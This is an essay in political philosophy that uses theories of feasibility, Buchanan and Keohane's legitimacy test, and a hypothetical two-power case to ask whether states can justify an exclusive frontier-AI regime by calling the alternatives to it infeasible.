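# Feasibility in nonideal political theory and the alternatives to an exclusive AI regime

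## Why the verdict on an exclusive AI regime depends on what is feasible

An outcome is feasible, roughly, if some agent could bring it about. Philosophers dispute the exact account, and the dispute matters outside philosophy because people often defend institutions by comparing them with the available alternatives. A supporter of the UN Security Council may grant that it is slow and unfair but still hold that states should back it because nothing better is available. Whether that defense succeeds depends on which alternatives count as available.

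The same defence would suit an exclusive AI regime, meaning an international arrangement that lets a few states develop frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) and denies this to the rest. No such regime exists. The United States and China have made a much narrower agreement that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. But the members of an exclusive regime could argue that unrestricted development is dangerous and that, although a broader arrangement might be better in principle, the powerful states will not join one, so the exclusive regime is the best available option. This argument is odd because the powerful states making it would be citing their own refusal to join.

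### Political philosophy when some actors do not comply

Arguments of this kind belong to nonideal theory, the part of political philosophy about what to do when some actors do not comply with justice or when conditions are unfavourable. The contrast with ideal theory comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* appeared in 1971. Rawls began with ideal theory, which assumes that everyone complies with the principles of justice and that society is developed enough to put them into practice. Nonideal theory drops one or both assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains that he meant the contrast to cover societies as well as citizens. In ideal theory he sets aside aggressive war between states, just as he sets aside crime within them, and in nonideal theory he then asks how other states should treat an aggressor. Refusing to join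 a fair treaty is much milder than aggression, but it is still noncompliance if justice requires joining.

Philosophers have since used the label more broadly. Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, separates three debates under it: what people owe when others do not do their part, how far facts about feasibility should limit political principles, and whether a theory should describe a perfect end state or guide improvements from the present one. An exclusive AI regime raises all three. Some states will not do their part, they present their refusal as a fact that everyone else must work around, and any better arrangement has to start from present conditions.

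Other people's inaction can change what someone ought to do. In one of Valentini's examples, Jason knows that an activist is about to be unjustly imprisoned and that a big enough protest would prevent it, but nobody else intends to protest. Valentini doubts that Jason still ought to, since protesting alone would achieve nothing and earn him only hostility. In another example, the wealthy Sandra lives among citizens who will not give their fair share to the poor. She can help many more people at little cost to herself, so many would think she ought to give more than her fair share. Valentini concludes that no single rule covers such cases and that people ought to do what is reasonably within their power. Both examples concern other people's noncompliance, though, and neither includes someone who calls an effort hopeless because they themselves refuse to join it.

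Even those who think justice has nothing to do with feasibility need an account of which AI regimes are feasible. The philosopher G. A. Cohen held something close to that view of justice, which he took to be a value independent of any facts about the world. But Cohen also thought, in a passage that Valentini quotes, that facts determine which options are feasible when people have to weigh justice against other values and decide what to do. Choosing an AI regime is such a decision, so a follower of Cohen needs this account as much as a follower of Rawls does.

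### The right to rule

An exclusive AI regime may well be unjust. Its defenders can concede this and still claim that it is legitimate, and the concession weakens their case less than one might expect.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber used "legitimate" in a descriptive sense, in which an institution is legitimate if people believe in its authority. In the normative sense, which matters here, a legitimate institution has the right to rule, whatever people believe. According to Buchanan and Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), this right means that the agents of bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance. It also means that the people and states under the rules have reasons to follow them, or at least not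 to interfere, that do not depend on liking each rule. For example, a club member who agreed to the club's rules has such a reason to follow even a rule they think is silly.

Whether an exclusive AI regime is legitimate makes a large practical difference to states outside it. If it is legitimate, an excluded state has a moral reason to respect its limits, even those it thinks badly drawn, and should respond to the regime's faults by pressing for reform. If it is not, the state may still comply because it fears sanctions, but it has no obligation to follow a rule merely because the regime issued it.

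Buchanan and Keohane gave two reasons for a standard of legitimacy less demanding than justice. They argued that states disagree too much about global justice for it to work as a common standard, and that even if states fully agreed, withholding support from every unjust institution would be self-defeating, because progress towards justice needs functioning institutions. Rawls, too, thought that an unjust institution could be legitimate, but he thought a just one always was. Philip Pettit disagrees with that last claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a just social order is still illegitimate if the state imposes it in the wrong way. On his view, good results alone would not give an AI regime the right to rule.

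Buchanan and Keohane also deny that the consent of states settles whether an institution is legitimate. Many governments abuse their own citizens and lack legitimacy themselves, so their consent cannot confer it, and requiring every state to agree would hand "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". Weak states often have little real choice about joining, since staying outside an institution such as the WTO is very costly. Buchanan and Keohane still strongly presume that a legitimate institution needs the ongoing consent of democracies that respect rights, though not of every one. An excluded state therefore cannot show that a regime is illegitimate just by pointing out that it never signed. It also has to address what the regime does and what could replace it.

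### The comparative-benefit test, clause by clause

Buchanan and Keohane proposed three substantive conditions for legitimacy. An institution must not persist in serious injustice, must not depart egregiously from its own procedures and professed goals (they called this integrity), and must provide a comparative benefit. Under the comparative-benefit test, an institution's legitimacy comes into question if an alternative institution would provide significantly greater benefits, is feasible, is "accessible without excessive transition costs", and meets the minimal moral standard.

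Buchanan and Keohane included the word "significantly" because they valued stability and did not want an institution to lose legitimacy whenever someone designed a slightly more efficient one. The benefits that count are chiefly those used to justify having the institution at all. For an exclusive AI regime, that would presumably be a lower risk of catastrophe, so a rival that was fairer but no safer might not count as significantly better. Buchanan and Keohane recognized this problem and acknowledged that their three conditions do not answer the familiar complaint that rich countries dominate global institutions and take an unjustifiably large share of the gains.

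Transition costs are the losses involved in moving from the present arrangement to the alternative. Since "accessible" is a requirement in addition to "feasible", an alternative can presumably be feasible without being accessible. For example, a regime might work well once established but be reachable only through a ruinous trade war. Only excessive transition costs disqualify an alternative, but whether a cost is excessive depends on who bears it. A cost that two rich states could absorb might cripple a poor one, and the test includes no rule for adding up costs to different states.

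The moral clause is deliberately minimal. It excludes only alternatives that persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, subsistence and freedom from slavery. A worldwide ban on frontier AI would fail this test if its enforcers starved a defiant country to uphold it, however much the ban reduced the risk.

Buchanan and Keohane did not define "feasible". They wrote that comparative benefit concerns "the current situation", but this hardly settles whether a regime that states could build over ten years is feasible now. They also did not say whether an arrangement remains feasible when the only obstacle is someone's unwillingness. Philosophers who write on feasibility distinguish hard constraints, which make an outcome impossible, from soft ones, which only make it less likely, and it is not obvious which kind unwillingness is.

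An alternative has to satisfy all four clauses, so a critic of an institution must establish every one, while a defender needs only to show that one of them fails. Even a critic who succeeds has raised a doubt about the institution but has not yet refuted its claim to rule, because Buchanan and Keohane treated their conditions as presumptions. The more of these conditions an institution satisfies, and the more fully, the stronger its claim.

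### The exception for institutions without rivals

Buchanan and Keohane also allowed that, in extraordinary circumstances, an institution might fail one or two of the three conditions and still be legitimate. This could happen if no feasible and accessible alternative existed, having no institution would be grim enough, and the institution plausibly had both the means and the political will to correct the failure. They had in mind, for instance, a body that lacked integrity but gave important protection to basic human rights when every other option was worse. Steady progress in freeing trade, by contrast, would not excuse human rights abuses.

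The exception suits defenders of an exclusive AI regime. They can easily argue that having no institution would be grim, since many people think uncontrolled competition over advanced AI could end in disaster. If the regime also has no feasible alternatives, this helps their case in two ways. It answers the comparative-benefit objection, because there is no feasible rival that could do better, and it provides part of the excuse for the regime's other failings, such as applying the rules strictly to outsiders and loosely to members.

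The political will to correct the fault is harder to supply. If the fault is the exclusion itself, members who declare that they will never admit anyone else give outsiders good evidence that they lack that will. They could answer that the fault is something else, perhaps poor inspections, and that they mean to fix it. Even so, it is awkward for them to rule out new members permanently while asking to benefit from the exception.

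### Why defenders reach for infeasibility

Defenders who call the alternatives infeasible may be right, and none of this implies that they are lying. But they have a motive to say it whether or not it is true. If a rival regime is infeasible, they don't have to show that it would be worse, which would take a lot of work comparing inspection systems, enforcement and likely effects on risk.

The insiders of an exclusive AI regime hold much of the evidence about its alternatives. Buchanan and Keohane observed that judging an institution requires information about the likely effects of its feasible alternatives, and that insiders usually know more than outsiders and sometimes keep it to themselves. They compared the outsider to a used-car buyer, who may reasonably infer that something is wrong if the seller will not let a mechanic look at the car. They proposed requiring institutions to justify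 their policies publicly and to release information that outside groups can check. This would help with questions such as whether inspectors could detect a hidden data centre. It would help less with a claim about what a government is willing to sign, because outsiders cannot inspect that willingness and the government can change it.

Nuclear weapons provide a similar real case. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states and denies such weapons to its other members. In July 2017, NDTV reported, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It forbids every party to develop, test or possess nuclear weapons, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), and it entered into force in January 2021. The United States, Britain and France stayed away from the negotiations.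 They said in a joint statement, which TASS reported in *UK, US, France not to sign nuclear weapons ban treaty*, that they did not intend to "ever become party" and that the ban "clearly disregards the realities" of international security. The UK government's *UK statement on treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons* defended the NPT and a step-by-step approach as the "realistic and effective route" to disarmament. In October 2025, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), submitted on behalf of all three governments, again denied that the ban was an effective measure.

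Britain objects that the ban does not address the obstacles to disarmament and might weaken the NPT, and a critic has to answer those objections on their merits. But Britain also stresses in the statement that the states with nuclear weapons took no part in the negotiations, and it is one of those states. They chose to stay out, and a ban without them is bound to look ineffective.

### Two powers, an excluded state and four options

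An invented example lets us study refusal without the history. In it, A and B are the two leading AI powers, and C is a state with some ability to develop frontier AI, but much less than A or B. These roles are plausible. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumed an American lead of around seven months over China and allowed for states outside the agreement with "much less but non-negligible capability". There are four options to discuss.

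| Option | Who may develop frontier AI | What A and B say |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | Any state that can | Dangerous, and to be avoided |
| Exclusive regime | A and B only | They will join |
| Inclusive regime | Any state, under common rules that all states, C included, help to make | They will never join |
| Worldwide halt | No state | They will never join |

The halt resembles real proposals, including the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

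Suppose that the exclusive regime would be safer than no agreement, and that the inclusive regime and the halt would each be significantly safer than the exclusive regime. Suppose too that neither of these two alternatives would violate basic rights or cost too much to reach once A and B were willing, and that the inspectors, money and technical means are available. These assumptions are meant to leave A and B's unwillingness as the only obstacle, though real AI governance fully meets none of them.

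If all four options are available, the exclusive regime is hard to justify, because the inclusive regime and the halt are both much better. If those two are ruled out, the only alternative left is no agreement. The exclusive regime is much better than that, and may even qualify for the exception. A and B changed the verdict by saying "never", although nobody has learned anything new about how safe or fair any of the options would be.

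Should the verdict have changed? A could sign an inclusive treaty tomorrow, so it is strange to call that treaty infeasible for A. But A may reply that its signature would be worthless without B's, and B may say the same about A's. C cannot make either of them sign. C's government would be foolish to ignore this when planning for the coming year, but a philosopher judging whether A and B have the right to rule over C is not planning. It also matters how firm A and B's refusal is. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) assumed that China would reject a deal that left it permanently in second place, and recommended threatening to restrict trade to bring about a mutual deal. They treated the refusal of permanent second place as fixed, and the refusal of a mutual deal as something pressure could change. Which kind of refusal is A and B's? And must C take their word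 for it?

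## How hard and soft constraints work

Whether A and B's refusal makes an inclusive regime infeasible depends on what makes any option infeasible. In *Political Feasibility*, the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith gave the answer that most later work builds on or attacks. They proposed one test that sorts options into feasible and infeasible, and another that compares how feasible they are. In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith then wrote both tests as formulas and argued that degrees of feasibility matter more than the division into feasible and infeasible.

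### From "someone can do it" to a formula

Lawford-Smith starts with the rough idea that someone can bring the outcome about and refines it in stages. "Someone" has to include groups, because a fruit-pickers' union could pick a whole vineyard before the grapes went bad, while one person could not. A group counts as an agent only if it has a way to make decisions and coordinate its members, as a union or a state does but a crowd of strangers does not.

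"Can" is harder to pin down. Lawford-Smith takes it to mean that the agent has, among its options, an action with some chance of producing the outcome within the relevant period. The period matters because people can often acquire an option they lack at the moment. Australians who have not registered to vote cannot vote today, but if registering only takes an online form, it would be strange to call their voting in the next election infeasible. The result is the test for binary feasibility (BF):

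BF(O) if and only if P(O | action) > 0 for at least one available action

An outcome O is feasible if some agent has an option that would give O a probability above zero. The vertical bar means "given", so the formula expresses how likely the outcome would be if the agent acted. It is meant to exclude how likely the agent is to act, and this exclusion will matter a great deal for states that refuse.

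Since any agent's option is enough, the formula can give odd results. Suppose Jonathan does not intend to run ten kilometres, but Stephanie could make him do it by threatening to put dairy products in his vegan meals. Stephanie's option makes it feasible *that* Jonathan runs ten kilometres, but whether it is feasible *for* Jonathan depends on his own options. Claims about treaties are often ambiguous in the same way. "An inclusive regime is feasible" leaves open who could bring it about, and it might be true of A and B acting together but false of C.

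### Hard constraints

A hard constraint either removes an action from an agent's options or leaves the action with no chance of producing the outcome. Some hard constraints, such as those of logic and the laws of nature, are timeless. For example, no policy can give every citizen more than the average income, and no treaty can give every state more than the average amount of computing power.

Other hard constraints are temporary. A construction project cannot spend more than its budget once the builders have raised all the money they can, but next year's budget may be bigger. Likewise, an inspectorate that needs two thousand trained inspectors cannot open this year if the world has only three hundred, but it could open once enough people are trained.

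Hard constraints can also be relative to an agent. Someone who speaks only English cannot give a speech in Portuguese this afternoon, though many others can. This constraint is temporary, because the person could take lessons, but others are permanent, such as an incurable paralysis that prevents someone from walking. C might be unable to make advanced chips this decade even though A already makes them, so a plan that relied on C's chips would fail, but the same plan with A's chips would not.

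Lawford-Smith observes that political theories rarely require something that no one could ever do. They are more likely to be wrong about what resources exist or what a particular agent can do. Her example is a proposal to make the Sahara arable with artificial rain clouds. Its feasibility depends on the state of the technology and the resources such a huge project would take.

### Soft constraints and the second formula

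Soft constraints, which only lower the chance of success, are mainly economic, institutional and cultural. Socialist reforms in a capitalist economy face an economic constraint, because the existing system and its supporters make them less likely to succeed. The rule that two-thirds of the US senators present must approve a treaty is an institutional constraint, because an ambitious treaty can get that many votes but often won't. Reforms that clash with a society's religion face a cultural constraint, because people resist them more and comply with them less. Lawford-Smith also counts other people's motivation as a soft constraint on what an agent can achieve, but not the agent's own.

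Scalar feasibility (SF) measures how much all this reduces the chance of success:

SF(O) = P(O | best action)

The best action is the one most likely to produce the outcome. To judge how feasible it is for someone to break a window, we should ask what would happen if they threw a brick at it, not if they stared at it.

### Why the yes-or-no test excludes so little

Lawford-Smith thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to the binary test. Wrongly dismissing a very good outcome as impossible would be a serious mistake, so she wants the test to exclude only what we can be fairly sure will never work. But almost every political proposal passes a test this cautious. A lone worker in the vineyard has virtually no hope of picking all the grapes in time, but anyone reluctant to assign a probability of exactly zero will still give her some minute chance. The harvest is then feasible for her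 in the same binary sense as it is for the union, and we need the scalar test to distinguish the two cases.

Lawford-Smith is somewhat uneasy about this permissiveness. She wants to avoid calling the end of global poverty feasible merely because every country could take steps that would end it if the others did the same. She therefore asks what is feasible for each country separately, treating the others' conduct as part of its circumstances. This lowers the scalar feasibility of ending poverty, but it is hard to see how it reduces the probability to zero, so the binary formula still seems to count the outcome as feasible.

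The two formulas pose different problems for defenders of an exclusive AI regime. If they mean that an inclusive regime is infeasible in the binary sense, they need to identify a hard constraint, and the only candidate in the invented case is refusal. If they mean that the inclusive regime has low scalar feasibility, they have said only that it is unlikely. Because the comparative-benefit test has a yes-or-no clause about feasibility, they would also need to say how unlikely an alternative must be before it is excluded, whether one in ten or one in a thousand, and why. Lawford-Smith does not give a threshold, since she treats low feasibility as something to weigh against other considerations.

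### Hard to do, but feasible

Lawford-Smith thinks it is a mistake to call something infeasible just because it would take enormous effort, as people often do. In her example, Brett could stage his wife's favourite opera to try to save their marriage. It would take all his time and money, but he has both, so it is one of his options. Betting everything on black at a casino is easy, but it doubles the gambler's money slightly less than half the time. A treaty that takes ten exhausting years to negotiate may therefore be more feasible than one that ministers could sign in an afternoon but would probably break.

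Some philosophers build costs into the concept of feasibility. Southwood's survey of the debate, *The feasibility issue*, describes accounts on which an outcome is feasible only if someone can achieve it without undue costs, and lists earlier work by Allen Buchanan among them. Southwood objects that an extremely costly option can still deserve consideration, because the alternatives may be even worse. Another reason to keep costs separate here is that the test Buchanan later proposed with Keohane already has a clause about transition costs. A defender who also counted them under "feasible" would be using the same objection twice.

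### When a long shot is worth more

Suppose C can afford only one of two projects. The first is to invent a way for inspectors to check what a data centre is doing without seeing trade secrets. The best research plan has a 10 per cent chance of working, and success would be worth 100 units on C's safety scale. The second is to set up a hotline for reporting AI accidents, which has an 80 per cent chance of working and would be worth 10 units if it works. Failure is worth nothing in either case.

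| Project | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection method | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Accident hotline | 80% | 10 | 8 |

The hotline is eight times as feasible, but C should expect more from the inspection method. If C had ruled out the method because it would probably fail, it would have chosen the worse project. The method remains the better choice as long as its chance of success is above 8 per cent.

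The choice depends on more than feasibility, though. If a failed attempt would leak secrets and leave C 5 units worse off, the expected value of trying the method falls to 5.5 (a tenth of 100, minus nine-tenths of 5). The hotline then becomes the better choice, even though the method is as feasible as before. For this reason, Lawford-Smith keeps feasibility separate from risk and desirability, and thinks that a very good outcome is sometimes worth pursuing even if its scalar feasibility is low. Feasibility alone rules out pursuing an outcome only when it is zero.

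### Is the line between hard and soft real?

David Wiens, one of the account's main critics, thinks the distinction between hard and soft constraints is a mistake. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) sets out his argument and replies to it. Wiens treats money, technology, institutions and motivation as resources. Each is limited, there are only so many ways to convert one into another, and people cannot use the same resources for two goals. He concludes that the supposedly soft economic and institutional constraints have hard limits too.

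Silva answers that this shows only that some economic and institutional constraints are hard. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith can agree that a theory that needed an infinite amount of money would fail the binary test. Other constraints are still soft. Silva argues that the United States has the resources for a fairer and more efficient healthcare system, and that the obstacle is the hostility of some voters, politicians and pressure groups, which persuasion and political bargaining could overcome.

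Wiens might reply that campaigners who spend years trying to abolish the Electoral College will have no resources left for healthcare. Silva responds that resources belong to particular agents. Volunteers with day jobs may have to choose between the two causes, but a senator only has to vote for the bill. Silva also thinks it would be bizarre to decide whether someone can bake a chocolate cake on Sunday by asking whether they could also cook all their other favourite dishes. It makes more sense to assess each option by itself, and to ask which combinations the agent has the resources for only when deciding what to do.

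This reply saves the distinction, but Wiens is right that combinations matter. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, calls options "co-feasible" if someone could carry them all out together, and warns that looking at actions one by one can hide that they are not. Rival institutions can be compared without being co-feasible. The world cannot have both an inclusive AI regime and a worldwide halt, but each can still be compared with the exclusive regime, because nobody proposes to have both. A lack of co-feasibility would be a problem if the inclusive regime needed every qualified inspector in the world and the existing nuclear inspectorate needed half of them.

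### Luck, skill and trying

Zofia Stemplowska objects that both formulas can count an outcome as feasible when a person could achieve it only by luck. Logic and the laws of nature allow someone with no medical training to perform successful open-heart surgery by accidentally making the right movements. The chance is tiny but presumably above zero, so the binary formula counts the operation as feasible. The scalar formula has a similar problem because it depends on the best available action. A thief can physically dial the right number on a combination lock, and the lock is certain to open if that happens. Opening it therefore seems perfectly feasible under this formula, even if the thief has no idea what the number is.

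Silva replies that the account is about intentional action. To be able to perform surgery, an agent needs the skill, the physical and psychological capacity to use it, and usually the opportunity. The amateur lacks the skill, just as someone who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it, even if they might by luck make noises that pass for a sentence. The same reply applies to the thief, whose real option is to guess.

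This is a sensible view of what agents can do, but it requires a change to the binary formula. The amateur could still cut at random and have a chance of success just above zero, so a probability above zero can no longer be enough. (Silva leaves open whether such an operation is strictly infeasible or merely very unlikely to succeed.) The change also matters for AI governance, because a halt that would last only if every secret AI project happened to fail would count as feasible under the original formula. A critic of the exclusive regime should not rely on such a fluke as the better alternative.

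Hamlin also objects more generally to Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's original comparison, which was based on how likely an agent is to succeed "given that he or she tries". Hamlin thinks this leaves the difficulty of deciding what counts as trying and which constraints to list. Trying to run 100 metres in a certain time could mean running flat out on the day or training full-time for years beforehand, and a time that is out of reach in the first sense may be achievable in the second. A government might likewise try to get a treaty by sending an ambassador to one meeting or by reorganizing its whole foreign policy around the treaty. Lawford-Smith's later formula deals with part of this objection, because "best action" means whichever attempt is most likely to work. But that attempt may use up everything the agent has, which is Hamlin's point about co-feasibility again.

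Hamlin would rather split feasibility into four aspects: resources, values, human abilities and motives, and institutions. Each has an absolute and a relative version. In the early twentieth century, space flight was absolutely feasible, since the laws of physics allowed it, but infeasible relative to what people then knew. It therefore helps to ask which sense someone means. The value aspect is less useful for the comparative-benefit test. Hamlin allows that respect for a moral value can make an outcome infeasible, but Buchanan and Keohane already have a moral clause, so including values in feasibility would again count one objection twice.

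### Feasible by when?

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith hold that an outcome infeasible now may become feasible later. Wiens finds this incoherent. He argues that if some long series of steps leads to the outcome, it was feasible all along. Silva offers same-sex marriage in the United States as a counterexample. In one long-running survey, support rose from 12.6 per cent in 1988 to 54.9 per cent in 2014, partly because younger generations replaced older ones, and the Supreme Court legalized it nationwide in 2015. Silva concludes that legalization had quite low feasibility in the 1980s and rather high feasibility in the 2010s.

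But that is a change in scalar feasibility, and Wiens's objection was about binary feasibility. Most of the disagreement disappears once we specify a date for the outcome. In 1988, legalization by 1990 was close to hopeless, but legalization by 2015 had a much better chance. Lawford-Smith's definition already requires a time period, so anyone who calls an AI regime infeasible should say by when.

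Wiens and David Miller also doubt that anyone can know what will be feasible in the distant future. Silva agrees about outcomes five hundred years away but thinks we can know more about the next few decades, because people can sometimes arrange matters in advance. Legislators can pass "sunrise" laws, which take effect many years later and so provoke less opposition now. In 2017 the French government similarly announced that it would ban sales of petrol and diesel cars by 2040. Such a plan can be reasonable even if nobody foresees everything that will happen in the meantime.

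AI changes so fast that we may be unable to judge what will be feasible even ten years from now. But if nobody can tell whether an inclusive regime will be feasible in 2040, defenders of an exclusive regime have no grounds for ruling it out. Silva reasonably adds that not knowing whether an outcome is feasible does not justify assuming that it is.

### Holding what fixed?

So far "feasible" has had one binary sense and one scalar sense, but on a multivocal account it has many more. Anyone who calls something infeasible is holding certain facts fixed, and the answer depends on which ones. The inclusive regime in the invented case is feasible if we hold fixed only the laws of nature and present technology, but infeasible if we also hold fixed A and B's current policies. On this account, neither answer is uniquely correct.

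The different senses share a common core. Given a chosen set of facts, an outcome is feasible for an agent if the agent could, consistently with those facts, bring it about by acting intentionally. To rule out the amateur surgeon, the definition also requires that the success be due to the agent's competence and that the agent could not easily have failed.

So nobody can rule an option out of a comparison just by calling it infeasible. They have to say which facts they are holding fixed and why those are the right ones for the question. The account gives no rule for choosing the facts, which is a serious gap, since A, B and C would mostly argue about that choice. But it does make one bad argument easy to spot, which is to assume that A and B stay out and then conclude that a regime including them is infeasible.

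### Which options are worth deliberating about

In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood grants that people use "feasible" to mean many things but thinks its central function is to settle what is worth deliberating about. Someone recovering from a surfing accident may wonder whether to take up surfing again. The fun is a reason to surf and the danger is a reason not to, but the feasibility of surfing isn't a reason either way and only shows that there is a decision to make.

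Southwood compares feasibility to legal jurisdiction. Australia can pass laws about mopeds in Australia, even foolish ones, but it has no power to make skateboarders in New Zealand wear helmets. Similarly, an infeasible action is one that an agent cannot settle by deciding. Nobody can hit a bullseye a hundred times in a row blindfolded just by deciding to, and if it happened, it would be a fluke. An action is not infeasible in this sense just because it would involve great harm or sacrifice. If creating a communist utopia would require massive human rights violations, perhaps people should not even consider it, but then considering it would be a moral error.

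On Southwood's account, each agent should leave infeasible options off the list of options it deliberates about, whereas low scalar feasibility only counts against an option. C cannot establish an inclusive regime just by deciding to, so C should leave that off its list, although it can still deliberate about whether to campaign for one. A and B might be able to establish the regime by a joint decision, but if their disagreement is truly intractable, Southwood would take that option off their joint list too. It is unclear whose list should supply the alternatives when we judge the exclusive regime's legitimacy.

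### Different judgements for different purposes

Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, accepts that Southwood has identified one use of feasibility judgements but denies that it is the only one. People also use feasibility to choose between options they are already deliberating about, by asking which is most likely to succeed. Carey describes at least four uses: settling what to deliberate about, allocating blame, predicting what will happen, and comparing a proposal with similar ones that have worked elsewhere.

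These uses depend on different facts. In one of Carey's examples, activists who want to abolish capital punishment have good reason to think that voters will care more about its cost than about human dignity. The activists should take these attitudes as given when they plan their campaign. But voters who could have responded to the appeal to dignity may still be blameworthy for ignoring it. Carey advises first identifying the purpose of the judgement, then using whichever account serves it best.

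Silva defended Gilabert and Lawford-Smith in 2019 but has since taken a more radical view. *The Philosophy of Feasibility* (da Cunha Cavalcanti Silva 2024), a doctoral thesis, argues that anyone who wants to posit no more entities than necessary should not believe in a property of feasibility. It also rejects an important argument for treating organizations such as states as agents. If the thesis is right, a defender of the exclusive regime would presumably have to drop the word "infeasible" and say exactly what someone is unable to do.

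A more immediate consequence of Carey's view is that an option can be ruled out for one purpose but not for another. C's planners may ignore the inclusive regime as too unlikely, but someone asking whether A and B are to blame for its absence cannot. Carey leaves the list of uses open, and it does not include judging an institution's legitimacy. It is not obvious which of the four listed uses is most similar. The comparative-benefit test helps outsiders decide whether to support an institution, which makes prediction seem relevant, since there may be little point in holding out for a rival that will never exist. But the test also bears on whether A and B have a right to rule over C, and it would be strange if they could strengthen their claim to rule by being predictably uncooperative.

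## Whether an actor's own refusal makes an option infeasible for it

In the invented case, A says it will never join an inclusive AI regime. Its ministers could sign the treaty, its legislature could pass the necessary laws, and its companies could let the inspectors in. A still calls joining infeasible because it opposes the idea so firmly. Whether A is right depends on how an agent's own will affects feasibility, and the main accounts of feasibility disagree about this.

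### What would happen if the agent tried

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, proposed what philosophers now call the conditional account, on which an act is feasible for an agent that would be reasonably likely to succeed if it tried. They reached it by rejecting the simple-probability account, on which an act is feasible if the agent is likely enough to do it. Their example is a parent so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper instead of watching his daughter's hockey game. Nothing prevents him from going, and it would not be hard, so it would be a mistake to call his going infeasible just because he almost certainly won't.

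Lawford-Smith's formulas also leave out how likely the agent is to act, but Brennan and Southwood require a reasonable chance of success, not just any chance above zero. They still allow some flaws of character to make an option infeasible. Their example is a bad sport who cannot shake hands with the opponent who has just beaten her without punching him in the face. They count a friendly handshake as infeasible for her. On their account, this must be because she would probably lose her temper even if she tried. The lazy parent, by contrast, never tries. A government would have the bad sport's problem if it sincerely opened its laboratories to inspectors but its security services kept hiding things from them.

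Governments and companies count as agents here, though only in a thin sense that leaves open what an agent is. Brennan and Southwood warn that people who say "we" ought to do something often have somebody else in mind, so they may ask whether it is feasible for the wrong group. If C's diplomats say "we need an inclusive regime", it matters whether "we" means C, A or everyone.

On the conditional account, joining seems feasible for A even if it keeps saying "never", because it would very probably succeed if it tried.

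### "Can't" and "won't"

Estlund (2020) defends a similar account in *Replies to critics*. He holds that people are able to do something if they would succeed by trying and not giving up too early. His character Messy Bill is too lazy to bring himself to take his rubbish to the kerb. Bill is able to do it because he would succeed if he tried, and he wrongs his neighbours by leaving the rubbish in the yard. Estlund also says he will never dance like a chicken while giving a talk, although it would be easy.

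In such cases, people naturally say that someone "can't bring himself" to act, which makes a fact about his will sound like a fact about his abilities. The word "infeasible" can cause the same confusion. In one of Estlund's examples, someone says that dinner at eight won't be feasible because they plan to catch the nine o'clock train. In the same sense, A could say that joining an inclusive regime is infeasible because A plans to stay ahead in AI. This describes A's plans, which A can change.

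Estlund objects to treating a sufficiently firm unwillingness as a limit on what justice requires, because justice would then require less of people the worse they were. If people were so incurably cruel that any workable institution had to accommodate their cruelty, justice on that view would require nothing better of them.

An unwilling person can make himself truly unable to act. In a variation that Estlund discusses, Scheming Bill sets up a device, perhaps a robot, that will stop him if he ever tries to take out the rubbish, so he really is unable to do it. Estlund takes no stand on whether Bill still ought to take it out, but says that we can blame him for the scheme either way. A has only announced a decision and has set up nothing that would stop it from acting otherwise.

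A decision can still reasonably affect what A's cabinet spends its time on. Southwood, who thinks that feasibility settles which options are worth deliberating about, observes that people who have decided to holiday in France may stop considering houses in Tuscany. Their decision does not prevent them from going to Tuscany. Similarly, A's ministers may have good reason not to reconsider the treaty every week, but this does not make the treaty infeasible.

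### When trying is the hard part

The conditional account asks us to imagine that the agent tries. Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, objects that this hides any obstacle to trying. He cites Prodipto Ghosh, a former Indian civil servant, who said it was not feasible for India to do more about climate change than make voluntary cuts, because doing more would severely constrain its growth. Wiens takes this as an ordinary use of "feasible", in which a government's reluctance to give up growth counts as a constraint. Estlund could reply that this proves little, because ordinary use also includes the eight o'clock dinner.

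Fear is a better example. When the stakes are high and nobody can be sure that others will cooperate, even well-meaning governments may be too afraid to try. Wiens suggests that international economic cooperation broke down in this way between the world wars. The conditional account can deal with part of this. It already counts the danger of cheating, because A's attempt to create a safe regime would fail if A opened its laboratories and B cheated. But it overlooks the case in which B would have cooperated and A was too afraid to try.

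Wiens therefore offers a resource-based account, modelled on economists' production possibility frontier, which is the limit on the combinations of goods that an economy can produce with its labour, capital and materials. He counts as resources everything people need to bring about political change, including motivation. On his account, an outcome is feasible only if people could reach it with the resources they have or could build up. He leaves open what else feasibility requires. A government that has used up its supporters' patience on an unpopular trade deal may have none left for an AI treaty. But motivation can also grow. For example, ministers could spend money and assign staff to joint inspection exercises with a rival, and come away more willing to trust it.

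This helps A only if A is incapable of choosing to join. Wiens says that motivational limits exclude the options people find themselves incapable of choosing, not every option other than the one they actually choose. Not wanting to join is therefore not enough. A would have to show that it could not become willing to join, even by using its other resources to develop that willingness.

### Two pianists

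An account that allows for people who are incapable of willing an act needs a way to tell them from people who are merely unwilling. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, gives the example of people so exhausted that they can no longer will themselves to stay awake. Looking for sincere effort will not always distinguish them from someone who just wants an early night, because people deceive themselves about how hard they are trying, and observers can always wonder whether someone who made many sacrifices was still holding back. Stemplowska proposes instead that an agent is merely unwilling if some incentive would get them to act.

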